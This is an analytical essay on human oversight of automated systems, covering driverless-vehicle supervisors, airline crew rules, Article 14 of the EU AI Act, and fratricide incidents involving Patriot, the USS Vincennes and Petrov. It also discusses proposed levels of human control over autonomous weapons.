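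Germany created the role of technical supervisor in 2021 for vehicles that drive themselves in approved areas with no driver on board. When a vehicle can't continue without breaking a traffic rule, for example because a delivery van is blocking the lane and the road has a solid centre line, it stops in the safest place it can and suggests a manoeuvre. The supervisor checks the data and approves or rejects the suggestion, but doesn't steer. The vehicle must not carry out a manoeuvre that would endanger people, even if the supervisor approves it. The supervisor must also switch off the automated driving when the vehicle signals that this is necessary, and contact the passengers if the vehicle has stopped itself.

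Much of a remote supervisor's work is closer to correction than to rescue. The German law can rely on a remote supervisor because it first requires the vehicle to reach a safe state on its own. The supervisor doesn't have to watch every vehicle constantly, and the law doesn't limit how many vehicles one person can supervise. The vehicle's owner must make sure somebody performs the supervisor's duties. An owner who assigns too many vehicles to one supervisor will therefore mostly cause long waits and blocked streets, as happened with Waymo's taxis in San Francisco.

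In the UK, a vehicle that travels with no user-in-charge needs a licensed operator, which is responsible for detecting and dealing with problems during the journey. This assigns the duty to an organisation, which is better placed than an individual employee to hire more staff or take vehicles off the road.

Crootof and colleagues mention two international road traffic conventions, from 1949 and 1968, that require every vehicle to have a driver who can control it. An amendment to the 1968 convention, in force since 2022, treats that requirement as met if an automated driving system complies with the relevant technical rules and the law of the country where it operates.

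On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted broader technical rules for automated driving. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must run a safety management system and present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, says the rules cover vehicles that can operate without a fallback user. This goes well beyond Regulation 157, under which a driver must always be available to take over. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) says the rules also set a shared method for validating the vehicles they cover.

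The UN forum adopted two versions because some countries approve vehicles before sale and others rely on manufacturers to certify their own. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists the version for countries that approve vehicles before sale as Regulation 185, covering cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles. The final draft changed the fallback requirements as late as June. The regulation takes effect only after countries have had six months to object. It will govern which vehicles manufacturers can sell, while national law will still set the duties of the person in the vehicle or at a remote desk.

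### Two pilots in the cockpit

EU rules require at least two pilots on all jets, and on turboprops with more than nine passenger seats, when they fly commercially at night or under instrument flight rules, which airliners normally use. American airline rules also require at least two. One pilot may leave the cockpit briefly during cruise, for instance to use the toilet, but the other must stay at the controls.

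Airline pilots have authority over the aircraft throughout the flight, so unlike a user-in-charge, they don't have to wait for the machine to prompt them before taking over. They also back each other up. One pilot normally flies, or manages the autopilot, while the other monitors. The second pilot can catch an error, take over part of the work in an emergency, or land the aircraft if the first falls ill. EU airlines must check their pilots' proficiency about every six months, whereas a driver who buys a highly automated car may never practise a takeover.

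Some manufacturers and airlines would like to fly with fewer pilots. Under extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), one pilot would sit alone at the controls for long parts of the cruise while the other rested. ECA, the European pilots' association, expects that the resting pilot would usually be outside the cockpit. Single-pilot operations would have only one pilot for the whole flight. ECA, whose members' jobs are also at stake, opposes both because it thinks they would make flying less safe.

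The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned research on both ideas from the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre. The final report, published in June 2025, concluded that it could "currently not be demonstrated" that eMCO is as safe as flying with a normal crew, according to African Pilot's *single pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*. AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) lists risks that present cockpit technology can't adequately reduce, including pilot incapacitation, fatigue, drowsiness and the loss of cross-checking.

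Flight 447 suggests why a resting pilot is a weak safeguard, since the captain returned from his rest only after the aircraft had begun to stall. A pilot who has just woken up would probably do worse. But two copilots were at the controls from the start, and the second, who had the same confusing instruments, didn't save the aircraft either.

EASA has not ruled out single-pilot flights. The researchers found that nobody could yet show smaller crews to be as safe as two-pilot crews, but they did not find that smaller crews would cause a particular number of accidents. EASA's *D-9 Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, from the same project, also carries a notice that its opinions are not necessarily the agency's. According to AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*, EASA will reconsider extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO) once manufacturers have developed and thoroughly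 tested a "smart cockpit" that can manage the pilot's workload, monitor the pilot's health, recognise security threats and provide an automatic backup.

EASA has put the burden of proof on those who want to remove a pilot. This is reasonable when the existing arrangement has a good safety record, but it can also keep a better one from replacing it. Airlines can't collect evidence from flights they aren't allowed to operate, so much of it will have to come from simulators.

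### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies to many industries. Article 14 requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. These include software that screens job applicants or helps run critical infrastructure, and AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Cars and aircraft have their own EU legislation, so Article 14 doesn't apply to them directly.

Companies don't yet have to comply with Article 14, because an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

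Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider, the company that develops a high-risk AI system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. It must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the organisation that uses it (the deployer) to carry out, or do both.

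The fourth paragraph lists what the system must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) Understand the system's relevant capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions. This supports both correction and resilience, because an overseer can't respond to a failure without noticing it.
- (b) Remain aware of automation bias. Awareness is a weak remedy, as Mackworth found when he urged his volunteers to pay attention.
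- (c) Interpret the output correctly. This mainly helps a corrector, though a fallback also needs to recognise output that makes no sense.
- (d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output. This is the corrective role, and it includes the power to refuse the machine's help altogether.
- (e) Intervene in the system's operation, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. This is the resilience role.

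Clause (e) assumes that the system has a safe state to go to. That is true of recruitment software, which can just stop, but less clearly true of a program that balances an electricity grid. A person who stops such a program may have to run the grid by hand, and Article 14 doesn't explicitly require the provider to make that possible. It also doesn't specify how quickly a person must be able to intervene. A stop button would seem to satisfy the wording of clause (e) even if most failures caused harm within two seconds, although such oversight arguably isn't "effective" under the first paragraph.

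The fifth paragraph adds a stronger rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example from their faces on camera. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have each confirmed it separately, except in policing, border control or asylum cases where this would be disproportionate under the law. The rule is meant to correct errors, and how much the second person adds depends on whether they check the match for themselves.

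Of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues proposed, Article 14 best covers power, in clauses (d) and (e), and knowledge, in clauses (a) and (c). Clause (b) touches on self-control. No clause covers an overseer's motives, such as the fear of punishment for a needless stop.

Much of this depends on the deployer. Crootof and colleagues criticised the 2021 draft because it required users of AI only to follow the provider's instructions, so nobody was responsible for the person and the machine together. Article 26 of the final Act partly addresses this by requiring deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. But it leaves deployers free to organise their own staff, and it sets no limit on how many cases an overseer may handle in an hour or how long a shift may last. A provider could supply a well-designed override button to an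 employer who gives the overseer 15 seconds per case. Regulators and courts would have to decide whether that counts as the necessary support.

Crootof and colleagues made other criticisms of the draft that still seem to apply. Many providers assess their own compliance, whereas a nuclear regulator can refuse a licence. A long list of abilities may also overload the overseer, or make that person easier to blame when something goes wrong. It is much harder to check whether an overseer has protected a fundamental right than whether a train has stopped.

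### Green's objection

A more basic objection, from the policy scholar Ben Green, is that rules of this kind can legitimise faulty and controversial algorithms without fixing them. An agency that would have had trouble defending an unreliable program can point to the official who signs off its results. Crootof and colleagues report that Green reached this conclusion by comparing more than 40 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments with research on how people actually perform. Overseers often approve whatever the algorithm recommends, or depart from its advice in biased ways.

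Martin and Waldman's study of the legitimacy of legal decisions gives some support to this worry, because it suggests that adding an official may make a decision more acceptable whether or not the official improves it. But the study measured how people perceived decisions, and didn't show that oversight rules lead agencies to adopt worse algorithms.

Michigan's experience with fraud-detection software is an argument for keeping such rules. Findings that went to an investigator were wrong less often than those the computer made alone, and many people would have preferred an investigator to no one. Green could fairly reply that a process that still got 44 per cent of the investigated cases wrong should not have been running at all, and that the promise of human review made it easier to keep running.

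If oversight rules were abolished and the law did not also ban faulty algorithms or require them to be fixed, agencies could keep using them with even fewer people in a position to object. Requiring a stop button at least gives a worried employee a way to intervene.

Green's criticism also applies better to correctors than to fallbacks. A government can often decide not to use an algorithm to detect fraud, but any automation an airline uses can fail, so the airline needs a plan for failure, and relying on a pilot may be the best plan available. False reassurance is still a danger, because a regulator might approve a weaker autopilot on the assumption that the pilot will cope.

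Green wants institutions to decide first whether an algorithm suits the task, and then to test, before adopting it, whether people can work with it as intended. Such a test would fit alongside Article 14. Before selling a system, the provider would plant realistic failures in it and measure how many the overseers caught in time while working at the pace the deployer planned. If they missed too many, the provider could not count them as a safeguard and would have to improve the system or add a different safeguard. EASA already expects this kind of evidence from anyone who wants to remove a pilot from the cockpit.

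## How human fallbacks have performed in air defence and nuclear warning

Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, operational tests of Patriot, the US Army's ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles, had already produced some of the same kinds of incident that would kill three airmen during the invasion. The Army did not act on these test results, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army's research laboratory who has worked with air defence systems for more than 35 years, had warned in a 1992 paper about the way the Army meant to use Patriot.

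### A system designed for heavier attacks

Patriot's two main modes are semi-automatic, in which it fires only after an operator approves, and automatic, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. One of the manufacturer's engineers told Hawley that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot covers a lower and much busier part of the sky, where objects are easier to misidentify, so the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode.

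In the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq fired ballistic missiles that came in too fast for people to handle each step of an interception, so Patriot crews switched to automatic. The US Army was very pleased with the results, and then cut its crews' training and experience. But the results were doubtful. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of people's role in air defence, contrasts the official claim that Patriot destroyed 79 per cent of the missiles fired at Saudi Arabia with a congressional report that put its success rate in the war below 9 per cent.

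In 2003 Patriot's task was again to stop ballistic missiles, and it could also defend itself against missiles that home in on radars. According to a summary report by the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles, probably all successfully, in a month when coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. At that ratio, a system that mistook only one flight in 4,500 for a missile would report about as many false missiles as real ones. But the crews had learned to trust the software, and the operating procedures were largely automatic. The board thought this suited a heavy missile attack, which the crews did not face.

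### The Tornado

Shortly before midnight GMT on 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery began tracking a British Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait. The Patriot crew's screen showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which attacks radars, heading straight for them. The battery sent an electronic challenge that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but got no reply. With about a minute to decide, the crew fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

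The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered the many types in use worldwide, not just those Iraq might have, and were broad enough that a descending Tornado met them. The aircraft's identification equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power, that gave the aircrew no warning. The battery could have tried a second, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio.

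The crew could have held fire, but they saw little reason to. The computer had already used the aircraft's failure to answer the challenge in classifying it. To the crew, that silence must have seemed to confirm the symbol on the screen, but anyone who treated the two as separate signs was counting the same evidence twice.

If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been hard for people who thought a missile was about to hit them, and the Army had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The inquiry considered the crew fully trained, though mostly in recognising general types of threat and not in spotting false alarms. *Meaning-less Human Control* quotes a later book by Scharre, which says that a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training made the decision to fire.

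### Eleven days later

On 25 March a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot received a warning that a radar was targeting him, mistook the battery for an enemy one and attacked it. *Meaning-less Human Control* reports that he destroyed the battery, while Fox News mentions only a radar.

By then commanders had told batteries to keep their launchers on standby, a precaution they introduced after the loss of the Tornado. A battery could stay in automatic mode, but it couldn't fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready". Hawley thinks the commanders wanted a second look before each shot.

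On 2 April, interference affecting the radar produced a track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries from battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the order had the same effect as an order to fire. With no ballistic missile there, the interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its carrier. According to The Register (2004), two Patriots hit the aircraft, and its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died instantly.

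The precaution put a person between the false track and the launch, but it failed because the officer either didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot in the rush. The captain of the USS John S. McCain made a similar mistake when he chose a manual mode without knowing what else it changed.

Operators can still abort a Patriot missile in flight. After one hit an F/A-18, an Army board decided that there had been enough evidence to abort it and recommended a reprimand for the officer. Hawley thinks the board judged in hindsight. He says the crews had done what their training and commanders encouraged, and he doubts that the launch crew even knew for certain that they had hit the F/A-18. Even if the board was right about the evidence, that doesn't show that anyone could have put it together before the missile arrived.

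After the second shootdown, the Air Force stopped allowing Patriot units to fire without specific permission, even in self-defence. They launched no more interceptors in that campaign. Fortunately, there were also no more ballistic missiles to intercept, because getting permission often takes longer than a missile's flight allows.

In 2004 the general in charge of the Army's air defence school asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The Army has since accepted that the system can be wrong and added checks on firing decisions. Trainees now practise on incidents like those of 2003 and learn to question how the computer classifies tracks. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that courses were not much longer than before and that soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became really proficient. Similar incidents still happened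 in tests of new software, particularly when events departed from the script. In his view, a weapon with a badly trained crew is "de facto fully automated", whatever its official mode.

### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes misread instruments that were largely right. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The airliner's route took it straight towards the ship. Its pilot didn't answer repeated radio warnings, probably because he wasn't listening to those channels.

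The Vincennes carried Aegis, a system that combines radar, tracking and weapons control. Aegis could track the aircraft but not identify its type, so the crew had to. One of them noticed a transponder code that Iranian F-14 fighters were known to use and announced an F-14, but the airliner was not sending that code. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) suggests that the operator's equipment was still set to the area around the airport and may have picked up another aircraft. One officer suggested that the tracked aircraft might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the command centre disputed that it was an F-14.

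Captain Will Rogers had less than five minutes to decide whether to fire after he learned of the possible threat. When the aircraft was between 15 and 12 miles away, a crew member began to report that it was descending, as an attacker might, though it was climbing. Rogers decided to fire between 20 and 30 seconds after the first of these reports. All 290 people on the airliner died.

Aegis may have contributed to the mistake about height. The system had automatically changed the airliner's track number to match the one used by the USS Sides, and the old number had passed to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. Rogers did not know about the change. The investigation never satisfactorily explained the reports that the airliner was descending, although the correct information was available on the displays on Rogers's ship.

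Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, endorsed the investigation and wrote that Aegis had performed as designed and that its sensor data were accurate. He also argued that the crew's errors had probably made no difference, because an unidentified aircraft that came from a military airfield, flew straight at the ship and ignored warnings would have looked hostile anyway. He held Iran mainly responsible.

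Crowe was judging his own service, and what happened on the Sides is some evidence against his judgment. Its captain had the same radar data and did not fire, because the aircraft wasn't behaving like a combat aircraft. The gunboat battle mainly involved the Vincennes and a third ship, so the crew of the Sides may have had more attention to spare. Their experience shows that the data could support the right conclusion, but not that Rogers's crew could easily have reached it.

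Both the Tornado and the airliner looked hostile partly because they were silent. Silence is weak evidence when innocent aircraft are often silent too. If every attacker and half of all airliners ignored warnings, silence would only double the odds that an aircraft was an attacker.

Rogers's case is relevant because a person who can stop a weapon can also fire it by mistake. He was not strictly a human fallback, since Aegis had not failed and was not about to fire by itself. Crowe recommended showing on the large screen whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and having a senior officer confirm important reports, especially those arriving just before a decision to fire. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reports that investigators faulted one commander for not properly checking what he told the captain. The Navy changed the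 Aegis displays after a seven-year research project.

### Stanislav Petrov

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, an alarm sounded in a bunker outside Moscow where Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was monitoring the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. The computer indicated that the United States had launched one ballistic missile, then four more. Relations between the two countries were especially tense because the Soviet military had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier. Petrov's orders, according to RFE/RL, were to pass the warning up the chain of command, but he reported a false alarm instead.

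According to Physics Today, he had two main reasons. He expected a real American attack to begin with a barrage of missiles, so five made no sense to him, and he distrusted the satellite system. The Daily Kos blog's *World War III almost happened on this day 30 years ago* (2013) claims that he had worked on the system's algorithms since the 1970s, which would help explain his doubts. Ground radar was more reliable but could detect missiles only some minutes later. It showed nothing unusual, which gave him independent evidence, but he had already formed his opinion by then.

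Petrov could not order a retaliation, but he could choose what to tell his superiors, and his choice seems to have gone against his orders. Nobody knows what they would have done if he had passed on the warning. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations said that retaliation required confirmation from several sources, according to a Wikipedia extract on the website RallyPoint. If that was the practice in 1983, the lack of a radar signal might have prevented a war even without Petrov's decision. But Russia had an interest in making that claim, and officers who expected an attack might not have waited for confirmation.

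One success is very weak evidence of how often people in Petrov's position would succeed. If only one officer in 20 would have made the right decision, there was still a 5 per cent chance that such an officer was on duty. People also remember that night because it ended well, which makes it even weaker evidence than a night picked at random. Nor does it show that Petrov was good at telling real attacks from false alarms. An officer who dismissed every warning would also have been right that night but, at least from the Soviet point of view, disastrously wrong in a real attack.

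### Two ways of organising supervision

Patriot and Aegis both have modes in which they can fire automatically while people supervise. But people had quite different roles in the Patriot incidents of 2003 and the Aegis incident of 1988.

| | Patriot battery, 2003 | Aegis cruiser, 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Who classified the aircraft | The computer, which showed the crew a symbol | The crew, using radar tracks, transponder codes and radio |
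| Who handled the information | Two operators in a command module, under a battalion headquarters | A roomful of specialists who reported to the captain |
| What the person had to do | Approve the shot or, in automatic mode, prevent it | Order the shot |
| Link with other units | Weak, and for the Tornado's battery mostly a radio relay | A data link with nearby ships |
| Where the error began | In the computer's classification | In people's reading of mostly accurate data |

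Patriot's crew had too little part in the decision. Hawley's main criticism of the automatic mode is that it gave operators few points at which to influence what the computer did. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control. On the Vincennes, many people were in control, but each of them could introduce a mistake that the next person accepted. More control helps only if somebody also checks the reports against the instruments.

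These few incidents can't show which arrangement is safer. The two systems faced different enemies 15 years apart, and their makers have since changed both. Aegis also wasn't at its best, because the ship was too close to the airport for the long-range radar to give Rogers the extra time to decide that it should have.

In two later disasters, crews again lacked outside information. They could hold fire but had little means of knowing when they should. In July 2014 a Buk missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight 17 over eastern Ukraine, killing 298 people. Its launcher was apparently working without the radar and command vehicles that normally accompany it, so the crew probably couldn't tell an airliner from a military transport. In January 2020 an Iranian crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 near Tehran, killing 176. According to Iran, the crew had received repeated warnings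 of cruise missiles, couldn't reach their superiors, and had about ten seconds to decide.

*Meaning-less Human Control* infers that the Iranian system was in manual mode, because its computer would not have confused an airliner with a cruise missile, which flies very differently. That is plausible, but it relies on Iran's account of what the crew believed. Incidents in the wars since 2022 are hard to assess for the same reason. Wreckage can identify a missile, and a government may admit that its forces hit the wrong aircraft, but neither shows what mode the system was in or what its operators saw. Without an inquiry like the one into the Tornado, such cases can't show whether a human fallback failed or even existed.

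### Can a person contain a malfunction?

Scharre thinks a person may be most useful for stopping a faulty weapon from repeating its mistake. In Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash*, he notes that Patriot's operators had physical access to the system in 2003 and could disable it after it had shot down friendly aircraft. Without a person in the loop, a malfunctioning or hacked weapon could keep attacking until it ran out of ammunition or somebody destroyed it. A remote "kill switch" might not help, because it needs a working communications link and software that still responds to commands. If many weapons shared a fault, the result could be "mass fratricide", the large-scale killing of friendly forces.

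The events of 2003 support only part of this. People intervened after Patriot shot down the Tornado, but the standby rule they introduced didn't prevent the F/A-18 shootdown. The Air Force's ban was more effective, but it was imposed by senior commanders after two fatal shootdowns, not by a crew who noticed a fault. The two shootdowns also had different causes. Nobody knows how many more aircraft Patriot would have hit without the restrictions.

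How much damage a person can contain also depends on how quickly failures follow one another. If a crew needs a minute to recognise a fault and switch the weapon off, they will stop it after about six shots when it fires at a wrong target every ten seconds, but can stop it after the first when the wrong shots are hours apart. In Iraq, 11 days passed between the two shootdowns, so commanders had time to discuss what to do. They would not have that time in a saturation attack, in which many missiles arrive together.

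Petrov's case may be better evidence for Scharre's argument. The satellite computer was not directly connected to a launch order, so a sceptical officer had the chance to stop the error from spreading. This suggests putting people where one automated system would otherwise trigger another, provided they have minutes rather than seconds to decide.

### Would certification protect people better?

In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019), Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot and a professor of robotics, argues that a person with too little time and too much information does not have meaningful control. She would rather require proof that weapons work before anyone uses them. In 1994, American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq mistook two American helicopters for Iraqi ones and killed all 26 people on board. People were fully in control, and one government investigation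 counted 130 human errors that contributed.

She uses the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade to argue that the decision that matters can come before the crew releases a weapon, when officials approve the target. The bomb went where its crew sent it, but the intended target was a warehouse about 500 yards away. The Central Intelligence Agency had supplied the wrong coordinates, and the review process had missed the error. Watching the bomb more closely might have helped a little.

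Cummings therefore proposes certification at two levels. Senior people would certify which targets are legitimate and under what conditions. Engineers would have to show through rigorous tests that the weapon identifies and engages such targets better than people do in similar circumstances. In her view, Tomahawk cruise missiles already meet this standard against buildings and other well-mapped fixed targets. Weapons that use machine learning to recognise moving targets fell far short of it in 2019, so she thought people should keep that task for the time being. She also wants to end American weapon makers' protection from liability when their products cause battlefield accidents.

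Proper certification might well have saved the Tornado. A test with friendly aircraft descending towards a base could have shown that Patriot's criteria were too broad. The Defense Science Board reports that the identification equipment had already performed badly in many training exercises, and the Board was "puzzled" that nobody had resolved to fix it. Because much of the necessary evidence already existed, a test would have helped only if someone had the authority to keep Patriot out of service, or out of automatic mode, until it passed.

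Rare errors also take a lot of testing to rule out. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or one in 20,500. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a new version would do better, a tester would need about 61,000 friendly flights without a wrongful shot. A simulator could provide that many, but its designers might well leave out surprises such as Patriot's radar interference and the Tornado's silent power failure.

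The Vincennes shows why testing the equipment alone would not be enough. Aegis might have passed, since its sensors worked and its crew made the identification. A useful certificate would have to cover the crew and equipment together, in the conditions they would face, and would lapse when those conditions changed. By that standard, a certificate Patriot had earned against mass missile attacks would not have been valid in Iraq, where friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

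## Rules for human intervention in weapons

A certificate that lapses when conditions change would restrict where an army may use a weapon. In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, the international lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher of technology Guglielmo Tamburrini apply a similar idea to the people in charge of the weapon. They think the amount of control a person needs should depend on the weapon's task, where it is used and how it works. Both belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which wants limits on autonomous weapons.

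The phrase "meaningful human control" caught on after 2013, when the British campaign group Article 36 began arguing that international law should require such control in every attack. Diplomats liked the phrase partly because it was vague. They could not agree on what makes a weapon autonomous, but most agreed that people should stay in control. Amoroso and Tamburrini try to work out what that would require.

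### Why a person should be able to step in

Part of their answer is the fail-safe actor, the person who stops a malfunctioning weapon from harming civilians unlawfully. The argument for having one goes roughly like this:

1. Machines make different mistakes from people.
2. A person would easily spot some of these mistakes.
3. The law of war requires attackers to take all feasible precautions to spare civilians.
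4. A person must therefore be in a position to prevent such mistakes.

There is good evidence that image-recognition software can make mistakes that even a tired soldier wouldn't. Researchers have got it to mistake a school bus for an ostrich and a turtle for a rifle. These cases don't show how often the software would go wrong in a war, because the researchers set out to fool it, but an enemy would have good reason to do the same.

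An operator's ability to spot the mistake depends on what they can see. Someone looking at a picture of a school bus would recognize it, but someone looking at a symbol for "enemy vehicle" would not. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had only a symbol. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore want designers to give operators understandable information about how the weapon is processing its data and why it proposes to attack.

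The step from the third premise to the conclusion is the weakest. The law requires only feasible precautions, and a person who can't see the target or has no time to act may not count as a feasible precaution. Amoroso and Tamburrini write only that it is "questionable" whether an army that removes human judgment can still meet this duty.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has suggested that machines might one day obey the law of war better than soldiers do. Machines don't feel fear, anger or frustration, and their designers can make them hold fire in doubtful cases. But Arkin thought "daunting problems" remained, including how to make a machine distinguish lawful targets from unlawful ones.

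Even if Arkin turns out to be right, it may still be worth keeping a person involved. Suppose a soldier working alone would mistakenly attack five in every 100 civilian vehicles, and a machine two. If the soldier supervised the machine and stopped half of its mistakes, only one would be attacked. A supervisor who is worse than the machine at the whole job can still improve the result, provided that the two make different mistakes. But as with any second veto, the soldier will also stop some lawful attacks.

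Speed is a harder problem for the argument. If a weapon fires two seconds after it picks a target and the supervisor needs ten seconds to check, the supervisor can't prevent the first wrong shot. The law can't require an impossible precaution, so an army might conclude that it doesn't need a supervisor. But commanders also choose which weapon to use and where. A commander who knows that nobody will have time to step in can take the precaution earlier, by switching the weapon on only where a mistake is unlikely to hit civilians. The argument therefore supports limiting where the army uses the weapon more than it supports having a person at the console.

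### Five levels of control

Amoroso and Tamburrini adapt a scale from the computer scientist Noel Sharkey:

| Level | What the program does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Nothing that decides the attack | Selects the target and starts the attack |
| L2 | Suggests alternative targets | Chooses which to attack |
| L3 | Selects the target | Must approve it before the attack |
| L4 | Selects and engages the target | Supervises, and can override the choice and abort the attack |
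| L5 | Selects and attacks targets within goals that people set beforehand | Nothing after activation |

A person is in the loop at the first three levels, on the loop at L4 and off it at L5.

They don't think any one level of human control suits every weapon. The Dutch government had proposed that commanders could exercise meaningful control while planning an attack. That may work for a bridge, which stays in place, but it helps much less with a moving target that the weapon finds for itself. Some campaigners wanted to ban all autonomy, which would have ruled out defences against rockets and missiles, such as Israel's Iron Dome, that few people had objected to.

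Amoroso and Tamburrini would instead have states agree on "if-then" rules. The "if" part of each rule describes three kinds of property:

- What the weapon is for. It may attack or defend, and its targets may be people or equipment. Its operators may know the targets in advance, or the weapon may have to find them.
- Where it operates, and especially whether civilians or friendly forces are likely to be there.
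- How it works. A weapon that waits in the air for a target, learns its behaviour from data or coordinates with others in a swarm is harder to predict.

The "then" part sets the level of control. Without an agreed rule, L1 or L2 applies. States could agree to allow L3 for targets that people have already identified and mapped, since the operator only has to confirm that nothing has changed. They could also allow it for targets the weapon finds in a simple environment, if a person confirms that no civilians are there. L4 might be acceptable for defending sites or vehicles with people in them. Amoroso and Tamburrini later narrowed this to defence against objects such as missiles. They regard L5 as incompatible with meaningful human control, although the later version allows a possible exception for weapons whose time and area of operation are so limited that a person has in effect chosen the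 target.

The levels describe what an operator is allowed to do, not how well they do it. Someone at L2 who always takes the program's top suggestion has no more influence than someone at L3 who approves everything. A careful L4 supervisor with half a minute to spare may prevent more mistakes than either. Amoroso and Tamburrini would add separate duties on training and design to address this, but those are difficult to put into a treaty because it is much harder to check that an operator is paying attention than to check that a weapon has an approval button.

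### A ship's missile defence

Suppose four anti-ship missiles appear 12 kilometres from a warship, flying at 300 metres per second. They will hit in 40 seconds, and the ship needs the last ten to shoot them down. At L3, an operator who takes ten seconds to check and approve each target can approve only three in the remaining 30 seconds, so the fourth missile hits the ship.

A rule might require an operator to supervise a weapon and be able to override its choices (L4) when it defends a crewed ship against incoming missiles and there is no civilian traffic nearby. The way the weapon works gives no reason for a higher level, as long as it follows fixed criteria and doesn't roam in search of targets.

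The operator's power to override the system may be of little use. If the system fires as soon as it has tracked a target, the operator may have only a couple of seconds to intervene, and can realistically stop it only after its first mistake. If it waits until the last safe moment, the operator has up to 30 seconds in total for all four targets. Designers could therefore make supervision more useful by having the system wait whenever it can safely do so, though civilians are safe mainly because none are nearby.

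If the same ship were in the Strait of Hormuz, under the route of an airliner, the rule would no longer apply because of the civilian traffic, and a person would have to choose every target. This would protect the airliner from a mistake by the machine, but the ship might not survive an attack by four missiles. Its captain would have to accept the danger or stay out of those waters. The crew could also still make a mistake at the higher level. Even L1 would not have saved Iran Air flight 655, because people classified it as a threat and ordered the shot.

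### A loitering munition over a town

A loitering munition, such as the radar-hunting Harpy, circles over an area until it finds something to attack. The newer Harpy NG can do this for up to nine hours. Nearly everything about using a loitering munition over a town calls for more human control. The weapon is offensive and looks for its own targets, there are civilians below, and the situation can change while it circles.

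Suppose that in any ten minutes there is a 1 per cent chance that something will make the attack unlawful, such as the enemy parking the radar beside a hospital. If the munition strikes ten minutes after launch, the commander's original judgment is still sound in 99 per cent of cases. If it strikes after nine hours, or 54 such periods, the judgment is still sound in 0.99^54, or about 58 per cent, of cases, which leaves about a two-in-five chance that the attack has become unlawful.

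The default of L1 or L2 applies here. The munition can report the radars it finds, but a person has to choose which one to attack. That person needs a recent picture of the target and its surroundings, a way to call off the attack if a bus pulls up, and somewhere harmless to send the munition, like the field the officer used over Kosovo.

Human intervention depends on a communications link, which an enemy can jam. Designers must decide in advance what the munition does without the link, for example whether it flies home or crashes in an empty area. An army could fairly complain that an enemy with good jammers would make the army's munitions useless while still using its own autonomous ones. This vulnerability to jamming is one of the main military reasons for wanting autonomy, and an if-then rule doesn't remove it.

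Armed forces have sometimes chosen tighter control themselves. Britain's Brimstone missile could originally search for targets on its own inside an area the operator had marked out. This did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force urgently asked for a version that let a person pick the target with a laser.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The American rules are less strict. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It sets out how to design, test and approve such weapons rather than banning them.

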